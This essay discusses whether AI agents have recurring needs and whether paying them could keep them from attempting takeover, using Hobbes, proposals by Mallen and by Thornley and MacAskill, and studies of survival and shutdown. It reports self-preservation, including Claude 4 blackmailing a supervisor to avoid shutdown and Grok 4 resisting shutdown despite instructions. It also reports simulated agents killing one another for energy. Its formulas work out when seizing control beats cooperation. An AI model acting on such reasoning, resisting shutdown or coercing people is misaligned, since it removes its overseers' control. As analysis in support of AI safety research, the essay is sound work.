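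This policy has a stopping point that doesn't depend on how much food the agent needs. Suppose the ration agent's chance of keeping its field for a year is *G*/(*G* + *R*), where *G* is its number of guards and *R* is its neighbour's number of fighters. For a 99 per cent chance, it needs 99 guards against one fighter and 990 against ten. The size of the ration isn't in the formula, so an agent that ate twice as much would need the same number of guards. The size of a reserve against bad harvests does depend on how much food is needed. If the household of ten doubled in size, and its field's yield and daily swings doubled too, it would need twice the reserve to keep its risk the same.

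The neighbour may also respond. Suppose each side feels safe only with 10 per cent more fighters than the other, and one side starts with 10. The other gets 11, the first replies with about 12, and after fifty replies the larger force has about 1,170. Neither side wants more food than before. They stop only when one runs out of resources or defeats the other.

The result is different if defence is easier than attack. If each side feels safe with 5 fighters plus 80 per cent of the other's force, both stop at 25 fighters. Hobbes allowed for something like this in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that no fixed number of people is enough for security, because the number needed depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear". A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage isn't obvious enough to tempt him to attack. This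 is a weaker requirement than mastering everyone who might be dangerous, and two neighbours can both meet it at once.

Hobbes named competition for gain, fear for one's safety, and glory as three causes of quarrel. Read (1991) points out in *Thomas Hobbes* that only glory requires other people to lose. Two neighbours who want only safety can both have it, and they fight mainly because neither can trust the other to disarm. The ration agent cares nothing for glory. If it lived among other ration agents with enough land for everyone, they could all eat every day without guards. They might arm themselves anyway, because none could be sure that the others would stay peaceful.

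### What a common power changes

A promise to stay peaceful doesn't solve this problem by itself. Hobbes wrote in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that agreements without the sword are only words, and that where no power is strong enough to enforce them, people may rely on their own strength. He proposed that everyone hand over their power to one person or assembly, the sovereign, on condition that everyone else did the same. Fear of the sovereign would then make people keep their agreements.

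Hobbes thought that people protected by a sovereign could feed themselves by their own work and "the fruits of the earth", without the sovereign supplying food. A sovereign would let the ration agent rely on its field without acquiring anything more, a possibility Hobbes denied in premise 3 of his earlier argument. The agent would have to give up its guards and perhaps pay a tax, but it would no longer have a reason to match its neighbour's forces.

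Even so, Hobbes expected people to keep taking precautions. He noted that they lock their doors at night and carry arms on journeys, even though they know there are laws and public officers. But a lock is a limited precaution, and its owner doesn't need to subdue the neighbours to feel safe. The larger contest shifts to relations between states, which have no common power over them. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies on their neighbours.

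Hobbes also thought protection had to last. People want security "all the time of their life", he wrote, so uniting for one battle or one war isn't enough, because they will fall out again once the fighting ends. A person needs a sovereign that lasts several decades, but an agent that expects to live for ten thousand years needs one that lasts far longer than any government has. Hobbes called the state a "mortal god", and it can fail in ways its subjects can't prevent.

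The protector might also turn on the agent. Read notes that a secure sovereign has no reason to weaken its subjects because, as Hobbes argued, a monarch's wealth and power come from theirs. This is a good reason to trust a ruler who needs farmers, but a weaker reason for an agent to trust a protector that could easily do without it.

### Satisfying an AI's cheap wants

An AI developer can act as a guarantor if its AI has acquired a want that the developer didn't intend but could easily satisfy. Redwood Research argues for satisfying such wants and compares them to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but good people have it too. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can get food without doing so. An AI that wants a high score on each task might similarly deceive its developers to get one, and would have less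 reason to do so if it could count on the score.

Alex Mallen, who wrote the proposal, points out that the analogy also suggests a danger. People who are fundamentally opposed to a government have more time and energy to organise a rebellion when they don't have to struggle for food. He adds that a hungry dog is more likely to obey a trainer who has food to give, but it is less helpful than a well-fed dog if the trainer can't see what it is doing or there is a spilled bag of food nearby. Mallen thinks an AI doing safety research that people can't check is more like the dog with a spilled bag.

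#### The indifference test

Developers would find out how much is enough by offering the AI a real choice on a sample of its tasks. One option is a modest payment for certain, such as a reward, money or a charitable donation. The other is a 99 per cent chance of whatever inexpensive thing the AI wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment. Developers would adjust the certain payment until the AI is indifferent between the two. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and the inexpensive thing it wants most is worth 1, that payment is worth 0.99. The AI would then get it on every task, possibly with a bonus for good work, unless developers catch the AI undermining their control.

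If a takeover couldn't bring the AI anything better than its favourite inexpensive outcome, it would attempt one only if

chance of success > 0.99 × confidence that the developers will pay.

An AI that is 95 per cent confident of being paid would need about a 94 per cent chance of success to attempt a takeover, while one that is only 50 per cent confident would attempt it at about even odds.

The ration agent with a present appetite is an ideal subject for this test, since one ration is the best thing it could get. An agent that wants a ration on every future day is harder to test. Mallen notes that the method assumes a separate want for each task, so that developers can repeat the experiment and vary what they give the AI. If an AI wants its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) kept permanently, developers can't honestly experiment in this way, because in the end they will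 either keep the weights or not. A lifetime of meals is also a single want that runs through every task, and nobody can fully satisfy it in one day.

#### Where the guarantee runs out

Mallen gives three conditions under which a satisfied AI might still attempt a takeover. First, the AI may have a more ambitious want that it didn't reveal. Satisfying the small want could then make things worse, as with the well-fed rebels, because the ambitious want would drive the AI's behavior. Second, the AI may be so powerful that it is almost certain to succeed. Third, it may overestimate its chances. Mallen doubts that vastly superhuman systems would stay content under human control unless they largely shared human aims.

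The third condition is that the AI doesn't believe the promise. Developers control much of what an AI learns about the world, so it can reasonably suspect that they planted any evidence of past payments. Hobbes's subjects, by contrast, could see whether the sovereign punished thieves. Mallen recommends that developers follow through even on experimental offers, because an AI that has seen false offers has less reason to trust real ones.

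The want may also grow. If a satisfied AI works less hard, developers may train it to try harder, and Mallen worries that this could cause "hedonic adaptation", after which small payments no longer satisfy it. The ration agent's need is stipulated to stay at one ration, but a developer who guarantees an AI's supply can't be sure that the amount it wants will stay the same.

### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

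Another proposal is to shape what the AI wants so that a small payment is always enough. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, whatever they ultimately care about. Developers wouldn't need to know whether an AI wanted paperclips or knowledge. As long as it cooperated, they would pay it real resources to spend on its own aims, subject to checks.

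Without this kind of training, an AI could require more resources than anyone could offer it. An AI whose score rises in direct proportion to its resources, and which has an even chance of seizing the universe, would turn down any offer of less than half the universe. It might also doubt that anyone would hand over that much.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend the score

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

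where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with $100 scores about 0.63, one with $394 scores about 0.98, and no amount of money brings the score above 1. The curve has the same shape as the score 1 − 2^(−*N*/1,000) for an agent that counts its lifetime total of rations.

They consider an AI with a 50 per cent chance of a successful rebellion, which would bring it an arbitrarily large fortune. A failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects a payment of *x* dollars, but is only 51 per cent sure that people will keep their promise. Rebelling scores just under 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the AI cooperates if

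0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5.

So e^(−0.01*x*) must be less than 1/51, which means *x* must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about 393.2. An offer of $394 is enough. The AI prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of everything, which Thornley and MacAskill admit may seem a little silly. They argue that an AI could hold this preference consistently, and that people don't need to find it sensible.

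The required payment depends on the gap between the two chances. If the AI were 99 per cent sure of being paid, about $70 would be enough. If it were 50.1 per cent sure, the payment would have to be about $622, and if it were 50 per cent sure or less, no payment would be enough to make it give up its chance at an unlimited fortune. As in Mallen's proposal, the guarantee works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed on its own.

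#### Why a longer life adds little

The $394 is an amount of wealth, which Thornley and MacAskill define as what the AI already owns plus the discounted value of all its future payments, so the AI doesn't need that much every day. If it discounts by 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to $39.40 a year forever, or a little over 10 cents a day.

A longer life therefore makes little difference to how much the AI has to gain. That wage is worth about $242 today if it lasts for ten years, $371 if it lasts for thirty, and $394 if it never ends. The corresponding scores are about 0.91, 0.976 and 0.981, so extending the wage from thirty years to forever adds only about 0.005. Even if the AI didn't discount future income, so that an endless wage gave it unlimited wealth, its score couldn't exceed 1.

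With this particular curve, the AI accepts the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million. That is useful to a guarantor, because past payments don't make the AI take more risks. But an AI that could keep its savings after a failed rebellion would still need the same offer of future payments to go on cooperating, however much it had already been paid.

The exact figure of 0.01 isn't essential. If it were 0.000001, the required offer would rise to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Forethought regards as affordable for a superhuman worker. An AI could also be too cautious. If its score levelled off after a few dollars, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than take a 51 per cent chance of $394.

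#### Whether training can produce such an AI

The proposal depends on training, and nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world. Developers would have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carried over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, used several methods to make the language model Qwen3-8B choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested whether it stayed cautious at astronomically high stakes. Thornley, one of the researchers, reports with MacAskill that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes another method, which trains a model from a written description of the desired character and, according to the paper's abstract, does as well as or better than the methods it was compared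 with.

These results suggest that caution can extend well beyond the examples used in training. They are weaker evidence about what a capable AI would do with a real opportunity, because a model has nothing to win when it answers a question about an imaginary fortune. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the gap between hypothetical and real choices is large, but they think caution may be easier to teach than obedience, since trainers can calculate exactly which gamble a cautious agent should choose.

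### Threats

If a small payment can secure an AI's cooperation, someone else might try to buy that cooperation. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a cautious AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If it is 51 per cent sure that its developers will pay $394 and no more than 50 per cent sure that an outsider will pay, it will still cooperate with the developers even if the outsider offers the universe.

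A critic of the proposal objected that an outsider could use threats instead. Suppose an adversary threatens to destroy the data centres the AI runs on, leaving it with nothing, unless the AI secretly helps the adversary take over the world. If the AI helps and the adversary wins, the adversary will protect what the AI has. Since the AI cares far more about its first few hundred dollars than about any later ones, it seems to have a strong reason to give in.

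One of the proposal's authors answered that developers can also leave the AI with nothing, by stopping its wages if it misbehaves. Their threat is more credible because they can watch the AI closely and have a record of keeping their word. The adversary may not be able to tell whether the AI really helped, so it might attack an AI that obeyed or spare one that didn't. The message might also be a test. On this account, the AI sides with whichever party can more closely tie its treatment of the AI to what the AI does.

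This reply is convincing when the worst either party can do is take everything away, but less so when someone can threaten something worse, because the score has an upper limit but no lower one. Suppose the AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones equally, and scores 1 − e^(−0.01*p*), where *p* is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. With 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, its score is about −485 million. It would give up any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of that outcome. The critic pointed out that a threat to make red paperclips would work even if it were barely credible.

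The author suggested that developers could promise extra payment to an AI that reported a threat, or make small threats of their own, but was unsure whether developers would find such threats ethically acceptable. The payment might undo some of the harm, but only if the developers could still pay after the adversary had acted.

The ration agent is less exposed to this problem because its score for a day, min(*x*, 1), can't fall below 0. Nobody can threaten it with anything worse than going without food or ceasing to exist. But a guarantor could still make that threat by supplying food only if the agent obeys.

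### Accepting a guarantee or seizing the source

The critic also argued that developers are a lasting danger to an AI that depends on them, because in any year they might stop the payments through error, institutional decay or a change of politics. The risk of relying on them accumulates over time, while the AI takes the risk of escaping only once, so a long-lived AI might eventually prefer to escape.

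A comparison shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose a guarantor feeds the ration agent every day, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for good. The agent could instead try to seize the source of the food, with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the attempt succeeds, the source has only a 0.01 per cent chance each year of failing. If it doesn't, the agent gets no more food.

If a supply fails at a rate of *h* a year and the agent discounts at a rate of *r* a year, the supply is worth

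1/(*r* + *h*)

years of food today. Without discounting, the guarantee provides 1/0.01 = 100 years of food on average, and the attempted seizure provides 0.5 × 1/0.0001 = 5,000. The agent should try to seize the source, even though it has an even chance of losing everything. At 10 per cent discounting, the guarantee is worth 1/0.11, or about 9.1 years of food, and the seizure is worth 0.5/0.1001, or about 5.0. The agent should then accept the guarantee. The two options are equal at a discount rate of 0.98 per cent.

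The last column of the table gives the chance of a successful seizure above which the agent would rather make the attempt.

| Discount rate per year | Value of the guarantee, in years of food | Value of a seizure that works half the time | Chance of success needed to prefer seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 455 | 10% |
| 1% | 50 | 49.5 | 50.5% |
| 10% | 9.1 | 5.0 | 91% |

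An agent that doesn't discount the future would accept a 99 per cent chance of losing everything in order to replace a guarantor that might last a century. An agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year would rebel only if it were almost certain to win. An agent that doesn't discount but has a limited horizon would also prefer the guarantee if that horizon is shorter than about 161 years.

The author replied to the critic that a cautious AI behaves as if it were short-sighted, even if it doesn't discount the future. At any moment it mainly wants about $400 more than it already has. At $10 a day it would have that in 40 days, long before the developers were likely to fail, while an attempted escape would put the money at risk immediately.

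The mathematics supports this. If the AI is paid for *T* days, its score from that pay is

1 − e^(−0.1*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ 0.1e^(−0.1*t*) d*t*,

which is the score of an agent that discounts its pay by about 10 per cent a day. With the guarantor in the example, it expects a score of about 0.9997, compared with at most 0.5 from the seizure. So the critic is right about an agent that simply adds up its rations, but the objection fails for one whose score levels off this quickly.

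However, the agent can accept the guarantee now and try to seize the source later, when it is stronger. At 10 per cent discounting, it would cooperate until its chance of success passed 91 per cent, then make the attempt. If the agent keeps growing stronger, the guarantor may therefore learn little from a long record of peaceful cooperation about what the agent will do next.

A second guarantor can also make the supply safer. Suppose either guarantor could feed the agent alone, and the agent can replace a failed one by the end of the year. If they fail independently, the yearly risk falls to 0.01 per cent, the same as for the seized source. Even an agent that doesn't discount the future then has no reason to attempt the seizure, because it would take an even chance of losing everything for no gain in safety. But two companies subject to the same government, or two rulers likely to go to war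 with each other, might well fail together, like the friends who depend on the same river.

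## AI agents that run for a long time

The agents that weighed a guarantee against a seizure were imaginary, and each had a recurring need because it was described as having one. Some AI agents now run for days at a time, but it isn't obvious that they need anything.

A persistent agent, an AI system that keeps running or keeps its memory and aims across many tasks, uses electricity and computing time. Its operator usually pays for them. The agent then needs power to run, but paying for it is not part of its goal. An operator can change this by writing a budget or a fee into the task. An agent that has to earn $5 a day or stop has something like the ration agent's need for as long as the task lasts. Training can also produce a desire that nobody wrote down, such as a desire for high scores or to keep running, and the model would carry it from one task to the next.

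It is hard to show that an agent's want comes from training, because the wording of a task can produce the same behaviour. Researchers can check by rewording the task while keeping the need the same. If the behaviour changes a great deal, the wording was responsible for much of it.

### How long agents run and what they keep

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a research project that ran for ten days that year. A clock woke the controlling agent 211 times, and the system cleared the agent's context, the text a model can work with at one time, 47 times. The agent therefore started afresh about once every four or five wake-ups and relied on files, including one that stated its goal. The project used 2,215 of the 3,000 hours of computing it was allowed on specialized chips. The agent lost nothing by leaving the other 785 hours unused, so the 3,000 hours were a limit rather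 than a need.

Other systems divide the work in similar ways. *Argus* (2026) splits long research into missions of limited length and carries the memory, the list of remaining work and the budget from each mission to the next. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a goal persists until the agent marks it complete, timed signals start new turns, and limits on turns, text and time can stop the run.

Such an agent's horizon can therefore depend on a line in a file. It can finish "repair this program", but it can never finish "keep this program running", so only an outside limit will end the second task. An agent that has lost its context knows nothing about last week's shortage unless its notes mention it. A goal can also shrink over many sessions. *Argus* warns of "goal drift", in which the objective becomes whatever the agent can finish.

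### Fees and bills

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, tests how well a language model can run a simulated vending machine while paying a daily fee. Each step is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger test of the same kind, reports that a later version of *Vending-Bench* lasts a simulated year and that in another version several agents compete, each running one machine.

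The fee is a recurring but limited need. If it were $2 a day, an agent with $730 in cash could pay for the whole year without selling another drink. But tests of this kind mostly score the money an agent ends up with, so every dollar above $730 still counts. If an agent in such a test accumulates as much as it can, the reason is the scoring rather than the fee. The fee also doesn't explain why the agent gets worse at running the business, since the fee stays the same. *AutoVend* also points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

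In 2026 some people gave AI agents real bills to pay. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), a post written in the agent's voice, describes an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. On 2 February someone gave it a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency and told it to survive by covering its own computing costs, or eventually shut down. After 12 days it had earned nothing. *$600 to Live* (sami, 2026) describes an agent that started in March with $600 and the instruction "Live freely". The budget was enough for 30 days at $20 a day, and the agent would shut down when the money ran out.

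An agent that earns nothing has to spend its reserve, like the household whose field fell short, and at $20 a day it would need $7,300 a year. If it earned slightly more than it spent, a moderate buffer could be enough. Neither post tests whether such an agent would stop at a buffer. Both are unverified, and a person may have shaped the text. Kai's instructions also made survival its goal, so its search for income shows that it followed instructions and isn't evidence of a want of its own.

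### A budget that can run out

A limited budget changes what an agent should do even if the agent attaches no value to survival. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, proved this for a "survival bandit", a model in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. Each payoff changes its budget, and the process stops if the budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of *b*, a payoff of *R* counts as max(−*b*, *R*). The value of an option is then

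E[max(−*b*, *R*)] + E[value of later rounds, if the agent is still running].

The first term favours gambling, because someone else bears any loss larger than the budget. The second favours caution, because a bankrupt agent collects nothing later. When the budget is small, caution is better over a long horizon, but gambling can be better when little time is left. An agent with a large enough budget ignores the danger of ruin and chooses whatever has the highest average return.

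Suppose an agent has $1 and can choose between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time guarantees $11. Starting with gold gives an even chance of ruin and an expected total of about $20 otherwise, which is about $10 on average overall, so silver is better.

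Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried this game informally on five language models. All five took the silver coin in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models trained to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) took the golden coin when they could reason without a limit, but switched to silver when told to reason as little as possible. The other two models also chose silver. The researchers presented these results as an illustration and did not claim statistical significance. The test involved no recurring need, and the wording of the prompt explains the gamble, since it told the models to maximize their expected returns and the golden coin does that.

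An agent with a bill to pay may take risks that leave its owner in debt when it is close to both bankruptcy and the end of its task. Jarne Ornia and colleagues showed that raising the penalty for a disaster above the agent's budget doesn't help, because the agent can't lose more than its budget. The owner can instead pay more for outcomes that only safer options produce, if any exist. A larger budget also removes the incentive to take these risks, but the agent in this model keeps collecting money because its score has no satiation point.

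### Agents that have to gather energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a situation much closer to the ration agent's. They used a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation. Moving takes 2 units of energy and standing still takes 1. An agent gains 50 units by reaching an energy source, and dies if it runs out of energy. It can also share energy, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The prompt included these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

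In the harshest test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood next to each other on a grid with no energy sources. An agent could last about 20 steps by standing still, and about 20 more if it killed the other. In a separate test, a single agent had instructions to fetch treasure to the north. The path was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that anyone who stepped on the poison would die soon.

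| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was playing a game | Followed the treasure order on a safe path | Followed it through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
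| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0 | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami concluded that some models have genuine survival instincts, probably absorbed from human writing. They saw support for this in GPT-4o, which attacked much less after they added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. But the agent had the same energy and faced the same danger in both versions, so the drop is better evidence that the prompt's wording affects behaviour than that the model has survival instincts. The standard prompt already mentioned dying and killing, and asked each agent to describe its thoughts and feelings. In the researchers' favour, preliminary tests with milder words than "kill" produced similar behaviour, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the extra sentence as without it.

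The tests were also small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model and condition. With six trials each, a gap as wide as GPT-4o's would appear about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. Five of the eight models never attacked in either version.

The poison test doesn't isolate a desire to survive either, because an agent that cared only about the treasure might also turn back if it expected to die before reaching it. Claude 3.5 Haiku turned back in two thirds of the poison trials, but it gave energy away in five sixths of the trials with two starving agents. A single fixed drive to stay alive would not produce both results.

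A longer simulation, with up to 60 agents, is more informative about satiation. Agents used energy to stay alive and to produce offspring, and only reproduction gave them a use for ever more of it. Once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down among the energy sources, as we would expect if their need for energy recurred but had a natural limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, which takes energy and is therefore hard to interpret as hoarding. None of the agents could have followed a long plan, because they remembered only the last three steps.

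A simulation that Fortune (2026) reported in May suggests that some models neglect their needs altogether. Groups of agents ran for up to 15 days, with a different model behind most groups. The agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. Those running on GPT-5-mini committed only two, but their simulation ended after seven days because they failed to prioritize their own survival. If all language models learn a survival instinct from human writing, it was too weak in this case to keep the agents fed.

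### Holding a quantity in range

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's *BioBlue* (2025) directly tested whether language models can stop once they have enough. Some of its tasks asked a model to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. At each step, the model read the current state and the reward for its last action. The reward was highest at the target and fell as the quantity moved away from it in either direction.

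Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that the models often did well at first and then failed in the same way. The models' effective goal gradually shifted towards raising one quantity without limit, especially when they had several objectives to balance. This happened long before the context was full, so the failures weren't caused by a lack of space.

Neither a recurring need nor the stated reward explains the failure, since taking more once the need was met lowered the score and the reward favored stopping. The more likely cause is something the models learned in training, perhaps a habit of treating more as better or of repeating their recent moves. Metoyer's agents failed in a comparable way, falling into pointless cycles under a bounded reward. The tests were simple text exercises, and the researchers inferred the shift in goals from the models' actions. Even so, this is the most direct evidence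 that an agent whose stated want is limited may act as if it had no limit.

### Whose future need it is

If a model acquires a want in training, it isn't obvious which agent has it. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. Each running copy, called an instance, may last only a few minutes.

How much it takes to satisfy the want depends on whether instances care about payments to each other. In Forethought's example, if each instance values a payment to another as much as one to itself, paying one of them 10 cents a day is enough to secure the cooperation of all. If they don't value payments to each other at all, a developer with 1,000 instances has to pay each of them, for a total of $100 a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every instance, since that works in both cases and for anything in between.

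How far into the future a recurring need extends also depends on which instances the agent cares about. An instance that cares only about itself needs nothing after its task ends, while one that cares about all later instances has needs for as long as anyone keeps running the model. It may also have a reason to create more instances. Suppose the ration agent adds up the rations that all its copies eat. With *n* copies eating one ration each, its score for the day is *n*. No copy wants a second ration, but another copy always adds 1, so the agent's demand for food has no limit. If it cared about the average ration per copy, it would gain nothing from making more copies.

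While preparing his proposal for Redwood Research, Mallen gave Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of it and a history question about the Stamp Act. He also offered the model a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. In one of two samples, the model chose the donation but said it had no desire for money, praise or continued existence that carried over between contexts. In the other, it declined to choose and said it had no desire for money, praise or donations that lasted between turns of the conversation.

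Taken at face value, these answers mean the model has no recurring need that outlasts a conversation. Mallen was unsure how far to trust them. In one sample, a summary of the model's reasoning included a denial that it was secretly a reward-seeker, which suggested to him that the model saw such wants as unwelcome. The draft it had just read discussed the dangers of hidden wants, so the draft's wording could account for both denials. In the sample where the model chose the donation, Mallen had mistakenly made that option at least as good as the gamble, so the choice is weak evidence. He mentions that developers have seen possible preferences against being retired in some existing models, which would suggest a lasting want.

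### When a means becomes an end

Training could make an agent want to keep running even if nobody intended it. People who judge an agent's behaviour often prefer a situation because of what it will lead to, and a training method may treat that situation as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that learns only from her choice can't tell whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health.

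They then show how much damage a small confusion can do. Their agent usually waits in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a means, with a reward of −1, and then an end, with a reward of *M*, before it has to wait again. If *M* is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, an agent that completes the cycle gets a total reward of 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the means a score of 1, a twentieth of the score for the end. The full cycle then earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying at the means earns 1 a step. The agent therefore stays at the means forever. By the person's real standard, it earns −1 a step, the worst possible result.

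Marklund and colleagues proved that a common way of learning rewards can cause this confusion. The method shows people pairs of short clips and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. If people also consider how good a position each clip ends in, and each clip is a single step from the same starting point, the learned score for a state becomes its long-run value plus a constant. The method then rewards reaching a good position as if that were the goal.

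Staying on could be such a means. An agent has to be running to do anything useful, and it can keep running indefinitely, while the results people care about come only now and then. If the people judging an agent favour clips that leave it charged and running, training might reward it for being charged and running. The agent might then protect its power supply even when it had no work left to do. The cause would be the training signal, not the daily need to charge or the wording of a task. So far this is a possibility, not something observed in language models. The strongest results cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends less neatly.

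### Whether models already resist being switched off

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that the evidence that AI systems resist shutdown is still too thin to support fears of catastrophe, though he accepts that some systems resist in some situations. In one experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

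Thorstad focuses on a more extensive test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked 13 models to solve mathematics problems. The models ran a command to get each problem. Partway through, they learned that running it again would start a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still answered later problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt specified that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over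 every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that a clearer prompt eliminated the resistance in three leading models. It was enough to tell the models that they could shut down by continuing to run the command. The resistance also disappeared when the prompt explained that a more capable system was about to replace them and that they would be wiped out. That explanation would have given a model that wanted to go on existing more reason to resist, so the result suggests that the resistance came from the unclear wording of the original prompt.

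Thorstad adds that the test involved no serious harm, that it was a single study of a single task, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. His last point is the weakest. The three models that resisted most were also the most capable, so later models might resist too, and an unclear prompt doesn't easily explain why Grok 4 still resisted two thirds of the time after the clarification.

Even if Grok 4's resistance was deliberate, it doesn't point to a recurring need. The models had an unfinished list of problems, and an agent with a one-time goal also has a reason to keep running until it finishes. A model that protected itself after answering the last problem, when it expected no new task, would be better evidence of a lasting desire to keep running.
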